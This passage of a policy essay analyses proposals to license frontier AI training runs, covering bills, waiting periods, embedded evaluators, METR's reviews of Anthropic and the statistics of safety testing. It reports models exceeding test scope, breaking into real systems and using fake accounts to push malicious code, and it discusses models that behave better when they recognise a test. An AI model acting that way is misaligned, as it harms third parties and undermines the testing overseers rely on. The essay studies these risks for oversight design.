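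In July the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* predicted that the industry and the administration could soon converge on this model. The details were still undecided, including which tests the body would run and how much power the SEC would have. By October the new body had not replaced the unpublished August framework, which Conner still described as the administration's de facto licensing system.

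### The ban and its definition

Sanders and Casar's bill would pause advanced AI development until a new agency wrote rules and set up a process for reviewing models. "Superintelligence" would remain illegal after the pause, and the agency would supervise the destruction of any that existed. People who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". In a statement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, Casar defended the bill by saying that cutting-edge AI is "less regulated than the average food truck".

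The bill's main weakness is its definition of superintelligence. It covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. Most people use the word for something far beyond human ability. Today's best models already match skilled people at much of programming, mathematics and medical diagnosis, so the ban might cover products already on sale. If Congress meant to ban those products, the bill should state that explicitly. If it didn't, the new agency would decide what counted as superintelligence, and the apparently absolute ban would depend on the agency's discretion.

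A second part of the definition covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. That ability is closer to what the sponsors fear, but a regulator would find it very hard to test for.

### Amodei's waiting period and embedded evaluators

Amodei opposes a general pause. His principles would require a company to assess the risks each time it starts training a frontier model or using one internally, and would require outside testing by the government or licensed organisations. The government could block a release, internal use or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk. The mandatory tests he called for in June would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

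Companies would also have to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with roughly the access of an employee who check whether a company's safety practices are adequate and match what it says about them. Anthropic has begun working with some voluntarily, and the White House has encouraged similar steps across the industry. Embedded evaluators resemble the FAA's delegated engineers, with the important improvement that they don't work for the manufacturer. An embedded evaluator might have heard about the Boeing pilot who took more than ten seconds to react in the simulator. It would still matter who paid the evaluator, and whether the company could end the arrangement after an unwelcome report.

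The newest element is a "waiting period" of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a "significantly" more capable model to improve its next ones. This would limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. The rule would be simpler to apply than a licence because the regulator would not have to decide whether the model is safe. Someone would still have to decide which models the rule covers and check that engineers were not using them to improve new models during the waiting period.

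Some critics think these proposals are too weak. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Lifland, who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wants an immediate pause in AI research and an international agreement to slow down. He also prefers a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research, because it would depend less on contested judgments about safety.

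Lifland reports that, in the group's own model, delaying one pretraining run (the main, initial stage of training) by six weeks while other research continued would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The estimate is very uncertain, and Lifland thinks it is slightly too low. If it is roughly right, the time taken to process a training licence would do little to slow progress, so licensing would have to prevent harm by refusing dangerous runs or attaching conditions to them. The estimate also weakens the complaint that a few weeks of review would cripple American companies.

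Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the plan's assumption that careful management and moderate caution can make the risks very small. He considers even Anthropic's standard of good practice "woefully inadequate". But he agrees with Amodei that federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed, and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. Lifland also supports the power to block training. He expects officials to make many disputed decisions but thinks that is better than leaving companies to weigh the risks of their own work.

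### Safeguards for independence

| Plan | Safeguards it contains | Safeguards it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Licensed verifiers, conflict-of-interest rules, CAISI's own authorised budget | Verifiers that the company doesn't choose |
| FRONTIER Act | Written findings, a hearing, court review of final orders, a yearly report by Congress's auditor on verifiers' independence | Fixed terms, Senate confirmation or removal protection for the under secretary; an independent hearing officer |
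| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | An expert advisory board | Separation from the president, who would choose the agency's head |
| Amodei's principles | Embedded evaluators, outside testers, a defined process | Statutory rules on appointment, removal and funding, which Congress would have to write |
| FINRA-style regulator | Staff and money from outside the government | Separation from the industry that pays for it |

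Courts would probably strike down removal protection, so its absence from the FRONTIER Act is less worrying than the power the bill gives a politician over the experts. A new under secretary for AI security would license the verifiers and receive the incident reports, but the commerce secretary would appoint that person and could issue an emergency order over their objection, as long as the secretary had consulted them. At the NRC, by contrast, staff publish their safety evaluation, so commissioners who disagree with it have to do so openly.

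Congress could copy that rule without raising constitutional difficulties. It could require the under secretary to publish a separate technical finding, with secrets removed, before each final order, and require the secretary to answer it in writing. The rule should also apply when the secretary decides not to act, because a secretary who is too close to the companies would be at least as dangerous as one who is hostile to them. The FRONTIER Act gives a developer several ways to contest an order, but nobody can contest a secretary's decision to ignore a verifier's warning.

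### Would licensing entrench the largest companies?

David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", and there is a serious argument that licensing would favour large companies. They can more easily afford to apply, and they employ most of the people who know how to test a model. They would help write the tests, pass them first and not sell their expertise to other companies. Each new requirement would look reasonable, but after ten years there might be four licensed developers and no prospect of a fifth. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, who have all proposed some form of oversight, run three of the companies that would benefit.

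The size of this effect depends on the threshold. If an application cost $5 million in staff time and testing, it would add about 4% to the cost of a $140 million run but would be only 0.05% of a $10 billion research budget. That is unfair to the newcomer but hardly prohibitive, since any company that can afford the run can also afford $5 million. The argument becomes much stronger if the threshold falls, or if it depends on a model's abilities instead of the computation used to train it. A university or an open-source group might then need a licence for work that costs much less than the application.

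The FRONTIER Act deals with entrenchment by putting the heaviest duties on the richest companies. A true training licence could not do this so easily, because a dangerous model is just as dangerous when a small company trains it. The regulator could instead charge fees proportional to the size of the run, publish its tests and lend its testers to small applicants. A waiting period also works against the leading company, which gains most from using its newest model for research and would lose part of its advantage to rivals during the wait.

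### Evasion and competition from abroad

Licensing works only if developers cannot train without a licence. Large runs are hard to hide for now. A run of 69 million chip-hours would need about 29,000 chips running for 100 days and roughly 40 megawatts of power, enough for some 30,000 American homes. A company could not easily conceal this from its staff, its electricity supplier and the owner of the data centre, which is why *Certified Safe* recommends better tracking of computing power and protection for whistleblowers. Evasion gets easier as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computation, or if they can divide the work among several sites.

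A bigger problem is that AI development could move abroad. An American law can't stop a Chinese company from training a model in China, and a strict licence might send researchers and investment to other countries. Opponents argue that the United States would then have less influence over the technology without being any safer. Amodei takes this argument seriously, and rejects a pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei's answer is that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and can protect its lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips.

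That answer works for a delay of a few months but not for a long one. Lifland thinks that making AI safe will take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, and concludes that the United States needs an agreement with China. Both could be right, because a modest licensing system doesn't need China's cooperation, but one strict enough to stop frontier training for years probably does.

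### Government control of a general technology

The last major objection is that a training licence would give the government too much power. Unlike a nuclear reactor, an AI model is something people use to write, learn, argue and run their businesses. An official who can refuse a company a training licence can also ask it to change what its model will say about politics, and the company has a strong reason to agree quietly. Londono (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, warns that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and already endangers constitutionally protected expression. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, two long-standing opponents of AI regulation, criticised the June shutdown as an escalation that should worry even people who dislike Anthropic's policies, according to R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels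 warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation* (2026).

Their warning applies more strongly to some plans than to others. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power requires a risk of mass casualties or enormous damage, and excludes risks from information that is already public. An official could hardly use it to punish a company for its chatbot's opinions without lying about the evidence. Amodei's test of "unacceptable risk to the public" would leave much more room for such abuse unless Congress defined the phrase. The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill would leave the most room, because companies could not resume advanced development until an agency under the president had decided on the rules.

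A licensing statute could go further than any of these plans by listing the only permitted grounds for refusal and forbidding any condition on a model's political or moral views. Companies would still be reluctant to sue an agency whose permission they would need for their next run. The law should therefore let other people, including the company's users and employees, challenge an improper condition, and require the regulator to publish every condition it attaches to a license.

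## Whether a regulator could judge a training run well

A statute can list the only grounds for refusing a training licence, but an official still has to decide whether those grounds apply to a particular run. For example, a company might apply to train a model with 10^27 FLOP, about twice Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. The model could have 2 × 10^12 parameters and train on about 8.3 × 10^13 tokens, according to the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D. At the chip speed and rental price in the earlier example, the run would need about 290,000 chips for 100 days and cost roughly $1.4 billion.

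The company can offer different evidence as the work proceeds:

| Time | What the company can show | Decision it can support | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Size, data, chips, security, forecasts from smaller models | Whether to start, with what security and stopping points | Which dangerous abilities will appear |
| Checkpoints | Tests of saved copies, compared with the forecast | Continue, pause or tighten security | What later training will add |
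| After training | Tests of the finished model and its safeguards | Who may use it, and for what | How it behaves outside tests |
| In use | Logs and incident reports | Widen, restrict or revoke permission | Incidents nobody noticed |

### Forecasts from smaller models

Officials can check a good deal before training starts. They can count the chips, inspect the data centre and hire people to try to break in. Nuclear and pathogen regulators already make similar checks on sites and staff.

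The model's abilities are much harder to judge in advance. A company can train a series of small models, plot how well each one predicts text, and extend the curve to 10^27 FLOP. These curves have been fairly reliable for average prediction error, but a small improvement on average can make a large difference to a long task. Suppose a cyberattack takes 50 steps and fails if any step fails. A model that succeeds at 95% of steps completes the attack about 8% of the time (0.95^50), while one that succeeds at 99% completes it about 61% of the time. Even a forecast as narrow as 95% to 99% per step would leave officials unsure whether the model would usually fail at the attack or usually succeed.

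*Certified Safe* warns that some abilities have appeared in unpredictable jumps as models grew. Anthropic raises the same worry about its own safety case in its *Risk Report* (August 2026), which lists among its limitations the possibility that abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

Experts also underestimated how much AI progress would speed up in 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected it to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year. The evaluation group METR also hadn't expected much acceleration, but later estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Forecasting the pace of a company's research is different from forecasting one model's abilities, but a licensing body would depend on the same small group of experts for both.

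A forecast can help justify letting a training run start, as long as the licence specifies what happens if the forecast is wrong, but it can't show that the finished model will be safe.

### What the compute count misses

The imaginary run is far above any existing compute threshold, but a later one with the same abilities might not be. *Certified Safe* estimated in 2024 that training computation was growing more than fourfold a year and that better algorithms were adding to abilities about as quickly. If efficiency improves fourfold a year, a developer could match this model with 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP after one year and about 6 × 10^25 after two, which is below California's threshold. A licensing body would then have to lower its threshold and take on many more applicants, or exempt models it would have examined closely two years earlier.

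METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that judging training runs by compute alone is already a serious problem. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR was confident the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, so an official who tracked only FLOPs would have missed it.

Checkpoints have a related weakness. Developers follow the main run with further training, including reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. A copy saved halfway through the main run has had none of this, so it will probably look less capable than it could easily become. Testers can first give the copy a short version of this further training, but that takes time, and a negative result still shows only that their version didn't bring out the ability they were testing for.

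A training licence would also have to cover the period after training, because companies use models internally before release. On 15 July 2026, only Anthropic's own staff could use its most capable model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to a real outside system during a test in January. A regulator that waited for an application to release the model would have acted too late. METR had argued in January 2025 that testing before public release was not an adequate way to manage AI risk (METR, *Updates*).

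### Models that recognise tests

Once the model exists, testers can examine it directly. In summer 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge in a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

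This was a useful discovery, but it doesn't give a precise failure rate. Nine failures in 43 runs is 21%, with a range of about 11% to 35% from the small sample alone. Even if all 43 runs had been clean, the true failure rate could have been as high as about 7%. The test also caused the kind of harm it was meant to detect. AISI has since stopped giving models internet access by default in its hacking tests, which makes the tests safer but may make them less realistic.

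XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer Claude models behaved better because they were better trained or because they recognised that they were being tested. The difference matters for a licence because a model that recognises tests could misbehave much more often in real use than in testing. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of the situations it takes to be real and never in one it recognises as a test. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, testers will see it misbehave 2% of the time, while the public will see it misbehave 20% of the time.

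A model that treats a situation as a test doesn't always behave well. In the four incidents that Anthropic disclosed in its September assessment, the company's testing partner had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had connected it to real systems, and Claude broke into some of them. Testers therefore also need evidence from ordinary use, which they can get only after somebody has allowed the model to be used.

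### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, has come closest to doing what a licensing body's reviewers would do. Several times in 2026 it examined Anthropic's case that its models posed little risk of catastrophe, though METR had no power to stop anything.

In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy and other material, and METR assessed the versions from 11 February and 3 March. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) was fairly favourable about the later version. METR thought Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly but could have done more analysis in places.

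The next review, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (May 2026), was much harsher. METR found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks from automated AI research. The report relied partly on a survey of how Anthropic's staff used models, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, wording and coarse questions. METR also said that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before it could do the research by itself. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions for the review, but METR did not examine whether the company was right to leave some evidence out of the report.

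Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had narrower access for the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. METR attributed the low risk much less to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

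Meanwhile METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks inside the company, from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny. They held around 15 interviews and studied internal data on training, benchmarks and AI use. Their estimates of how fast Anthropic's models were improving, compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, varied considerably with the method:

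| Method | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times | 1.3 to 3 |
| Anthropic's index of benchmark scores | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Same index, other analysis choices | | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times | |

METR guessed that AI's contribution to the research accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but called that judgment substantially uncertain. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

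*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In a private version that METR read, the company gave a central estimate just below a factor of two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, though it based this on what it expected from future models. The August statement was arguably true when made, but it would have misled a licensing body that had seen nothing else about how close the company was to the threshold.

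METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", and describes the redactions as a way to avoid helping other developers go faster. That is a respectable reason, since publishing the methods could speed up the acceleration METR was worried about, but the public still has to take METR's word for its conclusion.

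Redaction would do less damage to a licence decision, because the officials could read everything even if outsiders couldn't. They would also have a more basic advantage over METR, the power to require checks. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. A licensing body could have made that check a condition of the next run.

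### How well people and models judge safety plans

METR's reviewers judged one company's evidence, but a licensing body would also have to judge plans for work that nobody has done yet. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could choose the better proposal in 92 pairs of proposals for safety research. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models. Two scored near chance, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance.

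Guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even the best model in the original study did barely better than chance. Models that solve famous mathematical problems evidently can't yet be trusted to screen safety plans, perhaps because nobody can check a research judgment the way they can check a proof. A regulator could still use them for narrower jobs, such as searching logs or finding a missing calculation.

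The human figure is more worrying for a licensing body, which would rely mainly on people. An expert who agrees with the label 77% of the time disagrees on almost one pair in four. A majority vote of three experts would raise agreement to about 87% if their mistakes were independent, but people who trained in the same few laboratories tend to make the same mistakes. The labels are also expert opinions, and nobody knows how often the preferred proposal would have made AI safer. Choosing the better of two plans is also a different task from deciding whether one plan is good enough. The study gives a reason to use several reviewers and record their disagreements, but it doesn't measure how often they would wrongly approve a training run.

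### Staff, pay and the pace of releases

AISI is probably the best-staffed government tester. In 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year, and it advertised technical jobs at £65,000 to £145,000. Its American counterpart, CAISI, has had far less money. In 2024 Congress set aside up to $10 million for the body that became CAISI. That would pay for about 40 people at $250,000 each, including overheads, and leave nothing for computing. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months of 2026.

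Ordinary American federal salaries are capped at a little under $200,000, while Anthropic has advertised research jobs at more than $300,000, not counting shares. Some people will accept less to work in the public interest, as AISI has shown. But a licensing body that depends on them will fairly often lose its most experienced reviewers to the companies applying for licenses.

A regulator also needs to keep up with releases. Anthropic announced at least five leading models between February and September 2026: Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, the joint model behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. That is about one every eight weeks, and METR's assessment took eleven weeks. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) counts roughly five frontier developers. If all five released models at Anthropic's pace, they would produce about 32 a year. A regulator that took 30 days over each,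 the longest period in Trump's June order, would have nearly three tests under way at any time. If its reviews were on the scale of METR's, it would have about seven under way at once and need some 17 full-time reviewers.

A government that can pay for a hundred inspectors in other industries can pay for 17 to oversee AI training, or for three times as many. It would be harder to hire people who are good enough and to get them into the company early. AISI and CAISI test models largely with the developers' agreement, and neither can compel an American company to hand over an unfinished model. Khan notes that the government has classified intelligence and weapons expertise that no company can match, but currently lacks model access, the latest methods and the developers' talent.

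If the law is badly drafted, a lack of staff could also make oversight ineffective. OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal framework would require CAISI to evaluate models before release. But CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Khan points out that such a requirement constrains developers only as far as CAISI has the capacity to do the evaluations. Under a licensing law, the activity should remain illegal until the regulator decides, even if it misses its deadline, and the law should give the regulator enough staff that it seldom does.

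### What 30 good outcomes would prove

A licensing body would learn slowly from its own record. If each licensed run had a probability p of causing a disaster, the chance of 30 runs without one would be (1 − p)^30, which equals 5% when p is 9.5%. So after 30 approvals and no disaster, the 95% upper bound on the disaster rate is still about 10%. A statistical shortcut called the rule of three puts this bound at roughly 3 divided by the number of cases. Lowering it to 1% would therefore take about 300 runs without a disaster, and lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000.

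The true rate may be far below 10%, and reviewers may have other grounds for thinking so, but a clean record can't settle the matter. The calculation also somewhat overstates the evidence, because it assumes that the runs are alike. Each generation of models is more capable than the last, so 30 safe runs at 10^26 FLOP would be weak evidence about the first run at 10^27.

Near misses provide more information. If there were 50 near misses for every disaster, 30 runs without a near miss would put the upper bound on the chance of disaster per run at about 0.2%. Nobody knows the ratio for AI. The record for 2026 is also not clean, since Anthropic's four intrusions and the AISI incident all came to light within a few months.

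### A licence in stages

Since early evidence can't support a final decision, the obvious remedy is to make several smaller decisions. For the imaginary run, the licence could allow the company to:

1. train up to 10^26 FLOP, once inspectors have checked its security and recorded its forecast
2. continue to 3 × 10^26, if tests of the first saved copy roughly match the forecast
3. finish the run, if a second copy also passes
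4. carry out later training, with a small team using the model on an isolated system
5. use the model more widely inside the company, including for research on the next one
6. release it

Spacing the stages this way gives testers time to examine each copy while training continues. The run reaches 10^26 FLOP after ten days and 3 × 10^26 after 30, so they have 20 days for the first copy and then 70 for the second. Pausing training for the tests would be expensive, because 290,000 chips at $2 an hour each cost about $14 million a day, though the company could use them for other work during the pause. Drug reviewers tend to approve as deadlines approach, and officials who knew what a pause cost would feel similar pressure.

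By day 30 the company has spent about $420 million, so a refusal then would be painful but would still save 70% of the money. It would also come before the company had a finished model that someone could steal. But every approval makes the next refusal more awkward. The officials who agreed to the first three stages will have worked with the company for months and may not want to admit that they misjudged it. A different panel should decide on wider internal use, which is probably the most important decision in the sequence and the one the public is least likely to hear about.

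*Certified Safe* recommends checkpoint estimates partly because they would show how predictable training is, which nobody outside the companies can currently judge. The regulator could reasonably remove a stage if 20 runs in a row stayed close to their forecasts, and should add one if several ran well ahead of them.

### Evaluators, peer reviewers and incident reports

The staged licence depends on somebody seeing the results as they arrive. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff would get access much like an employee's, and said that evaluators should not hold shares in the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people from METR now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, though Anthropic can still require some redactions.

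Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few people and Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. By METR's own account, some of its staff also have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would often have to stand aside. One member of the November assessment team had also been discussing a job with Anthropic and had received an offer, which they declined. A colleague without the conflict reviewed the work.

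The criticism of METR's authority is clearly right, since METR itself noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access. The charge that METR is too friendly looks weaker after its May, October and November reviews, which all contained conclusions that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic. A statute could keep the useful part of the arrangement and remove the evaluators' dependence on the developer by having the licensing body choose them and making their access a condition of the licence.

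Evaluators are most useful when they try to break something. METR's *Updates* describes one employee who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI, with a similar result. A few person-weeks of attack produced definite flaws that the companies could fix, while much longer work on the pace of research produced an estimate between 1.3 and 3. The regulator should spend a good share of its effort on such attacks. It would also need tight security, because reviewers with deep access to several companies are an attractive target. METR suffered two security incidents in 2026, though it believes the attackers got nothing sensitive.

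Outside peer reviewers would help with the parts of an application that call for judgment. The HFEA uses them for embryo research, and in the Niakan case they asked good questions. In AI, most qualified reviewers work for the applicant or its competitors, and the plans they would read are trade secrets. Academics, retired staff and METR's researchers could do some of the reviewing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot on AI agents inside companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part, which suggests that competitors will accept the same outside reviewer.

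Outsiders also need to check incident reports. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for intrusions and found three. It found the fourth only because it was gathering transcripts to share with METR and noticed a set that the first search had missed. A second search covered roughly 481 million transcripts, sent 9.2 million of them to Claude for closer review, and found no others as serious. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing this, but its first count was wrong even though it was trying to be accurate, and a company with something to hide could report a much less accurate one. A licence should therefore require the company to keep its logs and let evaluators search them.

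### Publishing reasons

Ajeya Cotra of METR argues that discussing verification is somewhat premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that companies' claims on the subject are too vague for anyone to confirm or refute. Cotra recommends that outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other companies could copy what works, independent scientists could dispute the conclusions, and everyone could see which evaluators were good.

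This is a strong argument for publishing reasons, but METR's next major report, six weeks after Cotra's essay, showed how hard that is, because Anthropic's redactions kept most of the best evidence out of it. Khan suggests a partial solution in which the company files a complete version with a regulator in confidence, and somebody other than the company rules on disputed redactions. METR also lists what it had to leave out, which is worth copying. A licensing body could publish its decision, the tests it relied on, the reviewers' votes and a description of each omission. Readers would not be able to repeat the analysis, but they could tell whether the decision rested on hidden evidence.

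### Refusing when the evidence is missing

Even with all these remedies, officials would still have to decide what to do when the evidence is inadequate. Under the rule for strictness set out at the start, a body that considers a wrongful approval 99 times as harmful as a wrongful refusal should refuse any run with more than a 1% chance of being unsafe. Tests alone can't come close to showing that a run meets this standard. Even 300 clean trials would only just bring the upper bound for misbehaviour in the tested situation down to 1%, and the model might have recognised the test.

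For now, a company can also argue that its model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. METR mostly relied on this argument when it agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models was low. It is a good argument because testers can check it fairly directly. If experts with full access can't get a model to complete the dangerous task, the model probably can't do it. A licensing body could approve many runs on this basis without settling the deeper questions about a model's goals.

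The argument that a model can't do serious damage gets less convincing with each generation. At some point, an applicant for a run of 10^27 FLOP will have to admit that the model may be able to do great harm and show that it won't. No company can currently show this to METR's satisfaction. A body that put the burden of proof on applicants would then have to refuse this one and every other at the same level. That may well be the right decision, but it would amount to a pause on frontier training, imposed case by case by little-known officials, and companies would attack it as something Congress never approved. The statute should therefore state plainly that missing evidence is a ground for refusal and specify what evidence would be enough to lift the refusal.
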